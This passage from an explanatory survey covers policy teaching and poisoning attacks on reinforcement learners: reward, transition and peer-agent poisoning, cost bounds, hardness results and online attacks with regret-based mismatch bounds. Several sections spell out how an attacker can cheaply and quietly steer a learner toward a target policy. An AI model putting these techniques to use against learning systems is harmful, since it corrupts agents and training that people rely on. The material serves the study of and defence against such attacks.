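4. If the agent has adopted the target policy, the principal stops. Otherwise, the observed policy must be optimal for the true rewards plus the incentives, which gives new inequalities. These rule out the guess, and the principal makes another.

If no guess fits both the observations and the budget, the principal learns that the target is out of reach with the required margin.

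Suppose the principal in the two-state example knows that moving earns the agent nothing and that staying earns the same amount x in both states, with x between 0 and 1.5. The true value is 1. The principal guesses the midpoint, 0.75, adds the margin of 0.1 and offers 0.85 per move. The agent still stays, so x is at least 0.85. The midpoint of the remaining range is 1.175, so the next offer is 1.275, and the agent starts moving. The principal still doesn't know x and is offering more than necessary, since 1.1 would have been enough. The procedure looks for incentives that work within the budget, which may not be the smallest ones.

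With many states, the unknown rewards form a point in a many-dimensional region, and the counterpart of the midpoint is the region's centroid. Any flat cut through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side, so every failed offer removes at least that share of the possibilities. The margin also ensures that a failed guess rules out a small cube of rewards around it. From these facts, Zhang and Parkes derive a limit on the number of offers:

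$$
|S|\,\log_b\frac{R_{\max}}{\delta},\qquad b=\frac{1}{1-1/e}\approx 1.58,\qquad \delta=\frac{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma}
$$

|S| is the number of states, and R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that the agent could have. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and R_max = 10, the limit is about 16 offers per state, or roughly 1,600 for an environment with 100 states. No parent or retailer would run an experiment that long. In practice the procedure seems to need far fewer rounds. In a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states, where an advertiser tried to influence how a publisher arranged its links, Zhang and Parkes report an average of around 10. They used a simpler rule for that test, because computing a centroid exactly is very hard. Their rule picks a guess and incentives that satisfy all the inequalities with as much room to spare as possible.

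*Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to a principal who observes or cares about only part of the agent's behaviour.

A principal who wants the best policy the budget can induce needs a different stopping rule, because some other offer might do better even when the agent responds as predicted. The principal records the best result so far and considers only guesses under which a further improvement of at least κ is possible. When no such guess remains, the best policy found is within κ of the best one that the budget could strictly induce. Zhang and Parkes proved that this happens after finitely many offers, but did not prove the logarithmic limit for this case. They tested the method on the child walking home, in simulated neighbourhoods of up to 16 states. The budget was usually enough to get the child home after a visit to the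 park, but rarely enough to get the child to go straight home. The best rule for choosing guesses needed fewer than 7 rounds on average.

All of this assumes that the agent treats each offer as the last. In the two-state example, an agent that expected a third offer might refuse 1.275 and wait. Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009), in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, consider a principal who cares only about getting the desired behaviour, and an agent that prefers any of the possible offers to none. A sufficiently patient agent then eventually complies, since holding out for too long might make the principal give up. However, this result doesn't limit how much the agent can extract before it complies.

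### Changing more than the payments

Zhang, Chen and Parkes treat payments as one case of environment design, in which the principal can alter any part of the agent's surroundings within set limits. A website owner can rearrange pages to encourage uploads, and someone who shares a building with a robot can put obstacles in its way or change the lighting. The principal must know how the agent makes decisions and how each change affects the environment, but does not know the agent's preferences or abilities.

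The elicitation loop works here too, inside a binary search. The principal picks a target value halfway between the worst and best conceivable results, then makes changes until the agent's behaviour is worth at least that much or no remaining candidate description of the agent allows it. Either outcome halves the range. If results could be worth anything from 0 to 100 and the principal wants to be within 1 of the best achievable, the search takes at most 7 rounds plus one for each candidate description. That limit is manageable with a dozen candidates but uncomfortably high with a million. Zhang, Chen and Parkes obtain a logarithmic limit for cases where the remaining candidates always form a convex set, such as when the agent minimises a linear cost.

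### Forbidding actions instead of prescribing them

A designer may have no preferred policy and only want to rule some actions out. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, give the designer a list of admissible actions for each state. The designer changes the rewards so that every policy within ε of the best score takes only admissible actions in the states it visits. Among the reward functions that achieve this, the designer wants one that is close to the original and leads to a policy that still performs well on the original task:

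$$
\min_{\widehat R}\ \max_{\pi}\ \lVert \overline R-\widehat R\rVert_2-\lambda\,\rho(\pi,\overline R)
$$

The maximum is over all policies the agent might choose under the new rewards, so the designer prepares for the worst of them. The parameter λ sets how much performance matters compared with the size of the change.

This is much harder than forcing a full target policy, even though it asks less of the agent. With two admissible actions in each of 30 states, there are about a billion admissible policies. The designer can compute the cost of forcing any one of them, at least approximately, but doesn't know which has the lowest cost. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even if performance doesn't matter (λ = 0) and the designer would settle for a rough approximation. If N is the number of state-action pairs, then unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee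 a cost within a factor of N^((1−p)/2) of the minimum, for any constant p > 0. For N = 10,000, that factor approaches 100 as p shrinks.

The result concerns the cost of changing the rewards. If that cost didn't matter, the designer could easily stop the agent from taking forbidden actions by attaching a huge penalty to each one.

The problem also becomes easy when actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. For example, if a state has one admissible action with reward 2 and two forbidden actions with rewards 6 and 1, the smallest change that makes the admissible action best by a margin of 1 is to lower the 6 to 3.5, raise the 2 to 4.5 and leave the 1 alone.

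For other environments, Banihashem and colleagues propose a local search. It starts from the admissible policy that scores best under the original rewards and computes how much the rewards must change to force it. It then bans one of that policy's actions, finds the best remaining policy, and keeps the new policy if it improves the combined measure of reward change and performance. The search can miss the best policy, but it never returns one worse than the starting policy by that measure.

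The method was tested on three small grids. In one, the agent earns 10 for walking on grass, which the designer wants to preserve, and 50 for reaching either of two goals. The best admissible policy goes around the grass to the agent's usual goal. The search instead sent the agent to the other goal, which earned it less but required a smaller change in rewards. This lowered the objective from 9.46 to 7.92 (lower is better). The objective fell from 14.96 to 3.82 in the second grid and didn't change in the third, which had a cliff edge to avoid. The method needs a table of all states and actions, so it doesn't yet apply to learners that use neural networks.

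### Rewards that people can read

A well-meaning designer also has reasons to care about the form of the rewards. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) discusses three desirable properties. Invariant rewards preserve the optimal behaviour of the original task, as those from potential-based shaping do. Interpretable rewards are ones people can understand, and informative rewards help the agent learn.

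The last two can conflict. A single reward at the end of a maze is easy to understand but gives the learner no feedback until it reaches the end. A different reward for every step can guide the learner throughout, but nobody could check a full table of these rewards by eye. Explicable reward design aims for rewards that are both reasonably informative and reasonably easy to understand. The 2025 work also covers adaptive designs, including agent-driven ones that don't depend on a teacher.

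Policy teaching deliberately gives up policy invariance because the principal wants the learner to behave differently. When several changes would teach the same policy, interpretability still matters to the principal's choice among them. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would presumably avoid the one that is easiest to interpret.

### What separates a teacher from an attacker

The same program finds the incentives whether the principal's reward function describes a parent's concern for a child or a firm's wish to sell something the customer doesn't need. The rule against punishments, rather than the principal's intentions, protects the agent. If payments can't be negative, the agent can always keep its old policy and earn at least as much as before, so it never loses by its own standards. In the two-state example, it ends up with 11 instead of 10. Under Ma and colleagues' attack on the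 same example, the learner expects 10 from always moving but actually gets 0.

Banihashem and colleagues' designer has more power than the principal, because it can lower rewards and the agent cannot decline. The designer counts the agent's loss on the original task, but only with weight λ. In *Social Environment Design*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) address who should set the goal, proposing a framework for using AI in government and economic policy in which people vote on the objectives.

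Secrecy doesn't reliably distinguish attacks from well-meant teaching. A payment only works if the agent knows about it, so the principal must disclose the offer. But the principal needn't reveal that it will use each response to infer the agent's preferences, and the procedure works best when the agent doesn't suspect this. The cost term is also ambiguous because, as Banihashem and colleagues note, the same distance between old and new rewards can represent money spent or the risk of detection.

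Unlike Ma and colleagues' attacker, Zhang and Parkes' principal can't see the rewards. The convergence proof doesn't depend on motive, so an attacker who could add to a learner's rewards but not read them could run the same loop. But each failed attempt would give the victim another chance to notice, a risk the principal doesn't face.

The hardness results also apply to attackers. An attacker who would accept any of a large set of harmful policies may be unable to find the one that requires the smallest alteration, for the same reason that a designer can't find the smallest alteration that forbids an action. This gives the learner little protection, because the attacker can pick one harmful policy, solve the convex program for it, and accept a larger alteration than the minimum.

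## Can an attacker install a policy by changing how the environment responds?

An attacker can't always change the rewards. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, give the example of robots whose rewards depend on sensors sealed inside the machine. An attacker who can't tamper with the sensors might still be able to change what the robot's actions do, for instance by making the floor more slippery.

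Changing only the transitions doesn't always work. In the two-state example, staying gives a reward of 1 in both states, so a learner that always chooses to stay receives 1 at every step, wherever the attacker makes that action lead. A learner that always chooses to move receives nothing, so no change to the transitions can make always moving the better policy.

Most of the theory comes from Rakhsha and colleagues, who use an optimization program to find the smallest change to rewards, transitions or both that makes the target policy score at least ε higher than every other policy.

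### Checking one deviation at a time

The attacker's optimization problem has one constraint for each policy other than the target. With two actions and 100 states, that makes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 constraints, or about 10³⁰. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check the target's neighbours, which are the 100 policies that differ from it in exactly one state. In general, this reduces the number of constraints from |A|^|S| − 1 to |S|(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states.

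The proof assumes that every policy spends some time in every state. Write π†{s;a} for the neighbour that takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the target policy. The difference between their scores is

$$\rho(\pi_\dagger)-\rho(\pi_\dagger\{s;a\})=\mu(s)\,\big[Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,\pi_\dagger(s))-Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a)\big]$$

where μ(s) is the share of time that the neighbour spends in state s, with earlier steps weighted more heavily when γ is below 1. If the target outscores all its neighbours, then its action has the highest Q-value in every state, and it is the only optimal policy.

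Suppose a rival differs from the target in several states. Because the rival is worse, it would gain by switching to the target's action in at least one of them. Repeating such switches until only one difference remains gives a neighbour that scores at least as well as the original rival, since no switch lowers the score. A target that beats this neighbour by ε therefore beats the rival by at least ε.

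In the two-state example, the rivals to "always move" are its two neighbours, which stay in one state and move in the other, and "always stay". Suppose the attacker has swapped the rewards, so that moving earns a reward of 1 and staying earns 0, and the learner is equally likely to start in either state. The target then scores 1, each neighbour scores 0.05 and "always stay" scores 0. The margin over the neighbours is 0.95. This agrees with the formula, because a neighbour spends 95% of its weighted time in the state where it stays, and the Q-values of moving and staying differ by 1 there.

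If the target policy never visited some state, its action there couldn't affect its score, so it couldn't beat the neighbour that differs only in that state. The program therefore keeps every transition probability at or above a fraction δ of its original value. Rakhsha and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 in their simulations, which hardly restricts the attacker. They warn that a very small δ can make the environment slow to settle into its long-run pattern. A planner that maximises average reward might then choose a policy whose score is a poor guide to the reward it will collect in a limited time.

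### Redirect first, then cut the reward

Rakhsha and colleagues construct an attack that can combine changes to rewards and dynamics. It leaves the rewards and transitions of the target policy's actions unchanged, so each state keeps its value under that policy. The attacker can lower the Q-value of any other action by cutting its reward or by making it lead to lower-value states.

The attacker ranks the states by their value under the target policy. For each rival action that is too attractive, they take probability away from the highest-value states and give it to the lowest-value state. Moving a probability p from a state worth V to the worst state, worth V_min, lowers the Q-value by γp(V − V_min). This costs 2pC_p, where C_p is the weight on transition changes, because one probability falls by p and another rises by p. Cutting the reward by enough to have the same effect would cost γp(V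 − V_min)C_r, where C_r is the weight on reward changes. Redirecting is therefore cheaper when

$$\gamma\,C_r\,(V-V_{\min})>2\,C_p$$

The attacker works down the ranking until this no longer holds, or until the next redirection would lower the Q-value more than necessary. The attacker then cuts the reward to produce the remaining reduction in the Q-value.

For example, suppose a rival action leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.8 and to the worst state, worth 1, with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.9, C_r is 3, C_p is 1, and the action's Q-value has to fall by 3.5. Shifting the 0.8 to the worst state lowers the Q-value by 0.9 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.88 and adds 1.6 to the attack cost (ignoring the tiny remainder that δ requires). The attacker then cuts the reward by the remaining 0.62, which adds 1.86. The total attack cost is 3.46, compared with 10.5 for cutting the reward alone.

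Redirection also complicates the calculation, because a learner sent far away takes longer to return to the state where it made the rival choice and so makes that choice less often. The same difference in Q-values then produces a smaller difference in scores, so the attacker has to lower the rival choice's Q-value further to keep the margin.

### Bounds on the cost

The main quantity in the bounds is the amount by which a rival action's Q-value has to fall, relative to the target action's:

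$$\chi_\epsilon(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\rho(\pi_\dagger\{s;a\})-\rho(\pi_\dagger)+\epsilon}{\mu(s)}\right\}$$

The numerator is the neighbour's lead in score plus the margin. Dividing by μ(s) converts this difference in scores into a difference in Q-values. In the two-state example, each neighbour of "always move" leads by 0.95 under the clean rewards and spends 95% of its weighted time in the state where it stays. For a score margin of 0.095, χ is (0.95 + 0.095)/0.95 = 1.1. The best non-target-only attack on rewards lowers each rival's reward by χ, so here it lowers both staying rewards by 1.1.

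The upper bound is the cost of the construction above. For each rival action, it adds the redirection to the remaining reward cut, then combines these sums across state-action pairs using the chosen norm. To guarantee the margin after redirection, it uses a larger ε, which depends on the longest expected travel time between any two states under the target policy.

The lower bound applies to every successful attack. It is proportional to the largest χ with ε set to zero, which is the target action's largest Q-value shortfall in any state. The bound is smaller when the weights on changes are low. It also shrinks as the gap between the best and worst state values grows, because redirecting a learner then has more effect.

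The lower bound also contains the factor 1 − γ + γδα. The coefficient α measures how much the possible next states overlap. It is 1 if the next state never depends on the current state or action, and 0 if two state-action pairs have no next state in common. With δ at 0.0001, the term γδα is at most 0.0001, so the lower bound becomes very weak as γ approaches 1.

The two-state example illustrates how loose the bounds are. Suppose the attacker changes only rewards, C_r is 1, and the cost is the largest single shift. As the margin shrinks to zero, the lower bound approaches 0.05 and the upper bound approaches 1. The true minimum approaches 0.5, which the attacker achieves by raising both moving rewards and lowering both staying rewards by that amount.

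### When changing transitions is not enough

An attacker who can change only transitions is not guaranteed to succeed, unlike one who can set rewards freely. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) point out in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, an earlier version of the work, that the attack can fail when all rewards are equal or nearly equal. A policy's score is a weighted average of rewards, so if all rewards differ from each other by less than ε, no policy can outscore another by ε.

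They also give a condition that guarantees the attack is possible against a learner that maximises its average reward. The attacker treats the lowest-value state as a sink and redirects the troublesome rival actions towards it. This works if the target action's advantage over a rival that leads almost entirely to the sink is at least ε times the sum of one and the longest expected travel time under the target policy. The advantage is the target action's extra immediate reward, which may be negative, plus the extra value of the states it leads to.

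In the two-state example, the target action's immediate reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. Both states are worth 0 to a learner that always moves, so the attacker has no worse state to send a learner that stays. Failing the condition doesn't normally prove that an attack is impossible, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this example, an attack is impossible because the reward for staying is fixed.

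### Which versions are easy to compute

The reward-only program is convex because each policy spends a fixed amount of time in each state, which makes its score linear in the rewards. When the attacker changes transitions, alone or along with rewards, those times become unknowns too. The constraints multiply them by the transition probabilities, so the general program is not convex.

A non-target-only attack avoids this difficulty because it leaves the target policy's rewards and transitions unchanged, so the attacker can calculate the state values and travel times in advance. The constraint on each rival action is then linear in that action's reward and transition probabilities, even after accounting for the side effect of redirection. The optimization splits into a small, separate convex problem for each rival action in each state.

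For the harder versions, Rakhsha and colleagues generate several altered environments, including some that respond differently to the target policy's own actions. Starting from each one, they solve the convex program, which alters only the responses to actions the target policy doesn't take. The result with the smallest change from the original environment is an approximate solution. Trying more starting points takes longer but can find a smaller one.

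The attacks were tested on a chain of four states where the learner can go left or right. An action works as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the learner to a random state. The reward is 0.5 in two states and −0.5 in a third, and the experimenters varied it in the fourth. The target policy always goes right. Unlike in the two-state example, the reward depends only on the state, so an action affects reward only by changing which state the learner reaches. That should favour transition poisoning.

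Even so, with a discount factor of 0.99, the transition-only attack became infeasible when the required score margin exceeded 0.75. In the earlier version, where the learner maximised average reward, the limit was 0.85. Both figures come from the approximate search, so they may understate what an attacker could achieve. All attacks that could change rewards remained feasible, though they required larger changes as the margin grew.

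The joint attack had a much lower attack cost than changing only rewards or only transitions, and a much lower one than the joint non-target-only attack. Results were similar in a navigation task with nine states. When solved exactly, a joint attack should never have a higher attack cost than a single-channel one, since the attacker can always leave one channel alone, so the useful finding is that the reduction was large. Its size depends on the weights. Rakhsha and colleagues set C_r to 3 and C_p to 1, so completely redirecting an action added at most 2 to the attack cost, the same as changing its reward by 0.67. These weights favour attacks that use transitions, and a real attacker might face a very different trade-off.

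Rakhsha and colleagues also timed the attacks on longer chains:

| What the attacker may change | Convex? | Always possible? | Time, 4 states | Time, 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | Yes | Yes | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Rewards and transitions, rival actions only | Yes | Yes | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |
| Transitions only | No | No | 3.09 s | 126.97 s |
| Rewards and transitions, all actions | No | Yes | 8.35 s | 273.20 s |

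The joint attack on 100 states took about 450 times as long as the reward-only attack but still finished in under five minutes, so computing time would be little obstacle to an attacker on a problem of this size.

### Adjusting a few settings

Rakhsha and colleagues assume an attacker who can change each transition probability separately. Someone tampering with a physical system is more likely to have access to a few settings, such as surface friction. Each setting affects many transitions. Xu and colleagues study an attacker who adjusts settings like these at intervals while the victim learns.

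The attacker is also a reinforcement learner. It observes the victim's current policy and the changes made so far, then chooses another adjustment. The victim trains for a while in the altered environment, and the cycle repeats. The target policy can specify actions in only some states, leaving the victim free to choose its actions in the others. A partial target is more practical for large environments than one that covers every state.

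The attacker tries to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence rate between the victim's behaviour in the altered environment and the target behaviour in the original one. This rate measures how far the probabilities of one random process are from those of another, averaged over time. One part of it measures the change in where actions lead, and the other measures the difference between the victim's policy and the target. The total usually can't reach zero if the victim maximises its reward, because the victim would have to follow the target policy in the original environment, where that policy isn't optimal.

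An attacker that doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm practises on a proxy learner, which it can train and reset repeatedly, and then applies the resulting strategy to the victim. Xu and colleagues report that strategies learned this way transfer between learners with different algorithms. The attacker still needs to know how the environment works and how its settings affect the transitions.

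Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, remove that requirement. Their attacker can change the settings and watch the victim's states and actions, but knows neither the environment's transition probabilities nor the victim's algorithm. A neural network called an encoder compresses a recorded run into a short list of numbers. Two other networks, the decoders, use this list to predict the victim's actions and the environment's next states. During training, the list from one run is used to help predict a different run from the same stage of learning. This makes the encoder more likely to capture general features of the victim and its environment.

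The attacker also encodes examples of the desired behaviour. It tries to minimise a weighted sum of the distance between the two encodings and the change in the settings. In a grid-world navigation task, Xu and colleagues report results comparable to those of the 2021 attack with full knowledge.

The attacker doesn't need a model, but it needs a lot of access. To train the attack, it must start over many times, resetting the environment and using a victim that is just beginning to learn. It also needs examples of the target behaviour. An outsider who can interfere with only one training run couldn't practise this way and often wouldn't have the examples. Both methods also find attacks by trial and error, so they don't guarantee the smallest change or show whether a successful change exists.

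### Poisoning through another agent

An attacker who cannot change the environment may still be able to control another agent in it. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies a victim that learns alongside a second agent, its peer. The attacker changes the peer's policy, which affects both the victim's rewards and where its actions lead. The attacker tries to change the peer's default behaviour as little as possible.

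The simplest example lasts one round. The peer chooses a or b, and the victim chooses a, b or to do nothing. The victim gets 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch, and r for doing nothing, where r is between 0 and 1. By default the peer chooses a, so the victim does too. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

If the peer chooses a with probability q, the victim's expected reward is q for a and 1 − q for b. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so the attack can achieve a margin ε only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. With r = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, the smallest change to the peer's behaviour that works is to have it choose a 55% of the time. With r = 0.5, the attack fails whatever the peer does. An attacker who could alter rewards would succeed in either case by raising r to 1 + ε.

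With many states, it can be hard even to tell whether an attack exists. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding this is NP-hard by showing that a method for doing so could also solve 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Unlike Zhang and Parkes' principal, the attacker has already chosen the policy, and the hard part is finding peer behaviour that produces it.

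Checking a proposed attack is still easy, since a version of the neighbour result holds for two agents. Finding one is hard because the peer's policy affects both the victim's rewards and the time the victim spends in each state, and the constraints multiply the two. If the peer's actions affect the victim's rewards but not the transitions, the attacker can solve the problem efficiently, at least when the victim visits every state under the target policy.

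For the general case, Mohammadi and colleagues propose a search that improves the peer's policy in small steps. At each step, it calculates how often the victim would visit each state under the peer's current policy, treats those frequencies as constant, and solves a convex program for a better peer policy. The search can miss an attack that exists, so a failure doesn't prove that the target policy can't be installed.

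They tested the search on a two-agent version of the navigation task and on a warehouse where the victim orders stock and the attacker controls demand. By default, demand was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9. The target policy was to restock to 7 items whenever there were fewer. The search found attacks with a lower cost than simple fixed strategies or versions of the search that ignored cost or took large steps. Large steps also made the results unstable in the warehouse.

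The attack depended heavily on how much influence the attacker had over the peer. It took more effort when the peer followed its default policy part of the time, and when the attacker had too little influence, the search found no attack.

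## How does the attack work on a learner that is still exploring?

Against an online learner, the attacker has to tamper with the feedback one step at a time. In the attack by Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker still plans in advance, computing a single altered MDP in which the target policy is best by a margin, as in the attack on a planner. Each time the learner acts, the attacker draws the reward and the next state from this MDP instead of the real one.

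The learner then experiences exactly what it would if the altered MDP were real. An algorithm that reliably finds the best policy will therefore find the target policy, even if the attacker doesn't know which algorithm it is. The attack relies on the learner being competent, so it would fail on a learner that always acted at random. An attacker who can read the learner's Q-table can also vary the alteration as learning proceeds.

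### How regret limits the mismatch

Two averages over the first T steps measure the attacker's success and its cost:

$$\mathrm{AvgMiss}(T)=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb 1\big[a_t\neq\pi_\dagger(s_t)\big],\qquad \mathrm{AvgCost}(T)=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] is 1 if the learner's action differs from the target's and 0 otherwise, so AvgMiss is the fraction of steps on which the learner deviates. The number c_t measures the size of the changes to the reward and transition probabilities at step t, with a weight on each.

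Regret is how much less reward the learner actually collected over T steps than the best policy would be expected to collect. For a no-regret learner, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero.

For a learner that maximises its average reward, a short calculation connects regret to mismatch. Let V and Q be the values of the target policy in the altered MDP, counting rewards relative to the policy's average reward ρ. The Bellman equation is then Q(s, a) = R(s, a) − ρ + 𝔼[V(s′)]. Subtract Q(s_t, a_t) from V(s_t) at each step and add up the results. Most of the V terms cancel, leaving

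$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_t)-Q(s_t,a_t)\big]=\mathbb E[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]+\mathbb E\big[V(s_0)-V(s_T)\big]$$

On the left, a step that follows the target policy contributes zero. Every other step contributes at least ε/μ_max, where ε is the margin in scores and μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour of the target spends in the state where it deviates. On the right, the last term is at most twice the largest absolute state value, ‖V‖∞. Rearranging gives the bound that Rakhsha and colleagues use:

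$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{AvgMiss}(T)]\ \le\ \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]+2\lVert V\rVert_\infty}{T}$$

Suppose the attacker in the two-state example lowers the reward for staying from 1 to −1 and leaves the reward for moving at 0. The best policy is now to always move, which earns an average reward of 0. The learner loses 1 each time it stays, so its regret equals the number of times it has stayed. If regret after T steps is √T, the learner stays 100 times in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in the first million, so the mismatch (the share of steps on which it stays) falls from 1% to 0.1%.

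The proven guarantees for real algorithms are much weaker than this. UCRL, a no-regret algorithm that treats uncertain actions optimistically so that it will try them, has a regret of at most

$$34\,D\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

with probability 1 − δ. D is the time needed to get between the two states that are furthest apart. For the altered two-state example with δ = 0.05, this allows the learner to stay on 39% of the first million steps and about 4.5% of the first hundred million. These are worst-case limits, and the algorithm may do much better, but the theory alone doesn't promise the attacker quick results.

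When the learner discounts future rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues instead count the steps on which it takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. The margin makes the target the only near-optimal policy, so every deviation from the target is counted. Dividing the count by T gives the mismatch directly.

### Why the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone

An attack can require a large total change to the rewards even if the learner rarely deviates from the target policy. The smallest change to the two-state example, measured in Euclidean norm, swaps the rewards so that moving gives 1 and staying gives 0. Once the learner complies, it moves at every step, and the attacker has to add 1 to its reward each time. The average change therefore stays at 1 per step, even as the mismatch goes to zero.

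Rakhsha and colleagues avoid this with a non-target-only attack. They add two constraints to the attacker's program, which keep the rewards and transitions of the target policy's own actions at their original values:

$$\widehat R\big(s,\pi_\dagger(s)\big)=\overline R\big(s,\pi_\dagger(s)\big),\qquad \widehat P\big(s,\pi_\dagger(s),s'\big)=\overline P\big(s,\pi_\dagger(s),s'\big)$$

Lowering the reward for staying from 1 to −1 satisfies them. Moving, the target action, still gives its true reward of 0, so the attacker alters the reward only when the learner stays, subtracting 2 each time. If the learner's regret after T steps is √T, the total alteration over a million steps is 2,000, or an average of 0.002 per step, compared with 1 per step for the swap.

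The swap is the smaller change by the measures used for a planner. Its Euclidean norm is 2, compared with about 2.83 for the non-target-only attack, and its largest single shift is 1 instead of 2. Both attacks give moving a Q-value lead of 1. The non-target-only attack is better against an online learner because it alters only actions that the learner eventually stops taking.

In general, the average alteration is at most the mismatch multiplied by the largest alteration to any one action. It therefore goes to zero if the learner's average regret does. The total alteration can still grow without limit, as it does when regret grows as √T. The attacker also has to remain ready to intervene. If the attacker left, the learner would again get a reward of 1 whenever it tried staying, and it might eventually return to its old policy.

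### The smallest sufficient cut

When the attacker changes only rewards, the smallest sufficient cut to each rival action is χ, the quantity from the bounds on transition attacks. It is easier to interpret in terms of Q-values. Cutting a rival action's reward lowers its own Q-value by the same amount and changes neither V(s) nor any other action's Q-value. A score margin of ε requires V(s) to exceed Q(s, a) by at least ε/μ(s), where μ(s) is again the share of time that the neighbour spends in s. The cut is therefore

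$$\Delta^*(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\ Q(s,a)-V(s)+\frac{\epsilon}{\mu(s)}\right\}$$

with Q and V computed for the target policy in the original environment.

In the two-state example, a learner that always moves earns no reward, so V = 0. Staying once and then always moving gives Q = 1. With a score margin of 0.95 and μ = 0.95, the last term is also 1. The cut is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, which lowers the reward for staying from 1 to −1. If another action is already worse than the target action by a large enough margin, its reward needs no cut.

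Each action has its own threshold, so a larger cut to one action's reward cannot make up for too small a cut to another's. The same cuts are therefore the smallest whether the attacker measures them by their sum, their Euclidean norm or their largest entry. Ma and colleagues' attacker needed different changes for different norms, because raising one of the target's own rewards also affects the values of earlier states.

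Changing transitions seems to make this separation harder, because redirecting a rival action also changes μ(s). For a learner that maximises average reward, 1/μ(s) is the average time between visits to s. The neighbour takes the rival action when it leaves s and then follows the target policy until it returns, so

$$\frac1{\mu(s)}=1+\sum_{s'\neq s}\widehat P(s,a,s')\,T(s',s)$$

where T(s′, s) is the expected travel time from s′ to s under the target policy, which the attack doesn't change. The only unknowns are the transition probabilities of the rival action itself. A discounted version of the formula has the same property.

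Each constraint therefore involves at most one rival action, so the program splits into one small problem per rival action. Minimising each alteration also minimises the overall norm.

This separation also gives an exact test for non-target-only attacks that change only transitions. Low-value destinations make a rival action less attractive, but longer trips back to s increase the gap in Q-values that the attacker needs. For each rival action, the attacker picks the destination that minimizes the sum of its value and ε times the travel time back. If sending the learner there as often as the rules allow still doesn't produce the margin, no attack of this kind can succeed.

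### Simulations with two learners

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the online attack on the four-state chain and the nine-state navigation task that they had used for planners. They set the margin in scores to 0.1 and averaged the results over 20 runs. One learner used UCRL to maximise its average reward, and the other used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 and an exploration rate (the probability of taking a random action instead of the one that looks best) of 0.001.

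The non-target-only attack, which could change both rewards and transitions, made both learners follow the target policy at a low average cost. The unrestricted attack also changed responses to the target policy's own actions, and its total cost grew in proportion to time. The result was the reverse for planners, where the unrestricted attack had a much lower cost.

With UCRL, the average mismatch and average cost kept falling throughout the runs. With Q-learning, they fell and then levelled off. The constant exploration rate accounts for this. Suppose the learner needs N steps before its Q-value estimates are accurate enough to favour the target action in every state. If β is the exploration rate, the expected number of deviations over T steps is at most about

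$$N+\beta\,(T-N)$$

Dividing by T gives an average that approaches β instead of zero, so the attacker has to keep making alterations indefinitely. At a rate of 0.001, the learner eventually deviates on at most one step in a thousand. In the two-state example, where each deviation requires an alteration of 2, the alterations would then average at most 0.002 per step.

The experiments support the theory's two main predictions, about altering the target's rewards and about constant exploration. They give little guidance on which learners are harder to attack, as Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments used only one algorithm for each type of learner, and the environments had at most nine states. The attacker also knew the environment exactly, which it needed to calculate the alterations.

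### An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the learner

A seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to promote a product probably doesn't know how the market behaves or which ranking algorithm the platform uses. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack called U2 for someone in this position. The attacker sees each learner's states, actions and true rewards, and can replace the rewards before the learner receives them. It doesn't know the reward function, the transition probabilities or the learning algorithm, but it does need to know the lists of states and actions, the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and a limit on how noisy the rewards are.

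U2 attacks learners that face the same task one after another, such as personal assistants adapting to different users. The attacker uses the first learners to explore the environment and steers the rest towards the target policy. Unlike Xu and colleagues' black-box attack on transitions, U2 has a guarantee. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) also addresses attackers with limited knowledge, as do Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues for linear MDPs.

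The attacker records each true reward and replaces it with 0 or 1, chosen at random with equal probability. Every policy then has the same expected reward, but a competent learner still has to try every action because it starts with no information that the actions are equally rewarded.

To see why, suppose a learner almost never stays in A. In one environment, staying in A earns slightly more reward on average than a coin flip, by just enough that every near-optimal policy stays there. In another, it earns slightly less, and no near-optimal policy stays there. With so few observations, the learner can't tell these environments apart, so it will too often choose badly in at least one of them. An algorithm that performs well in both must therefore collect more observations. The required number grows with the inverse square of the learner's permitted error, so halving the permitted error roughly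 quadruples the number of observations.

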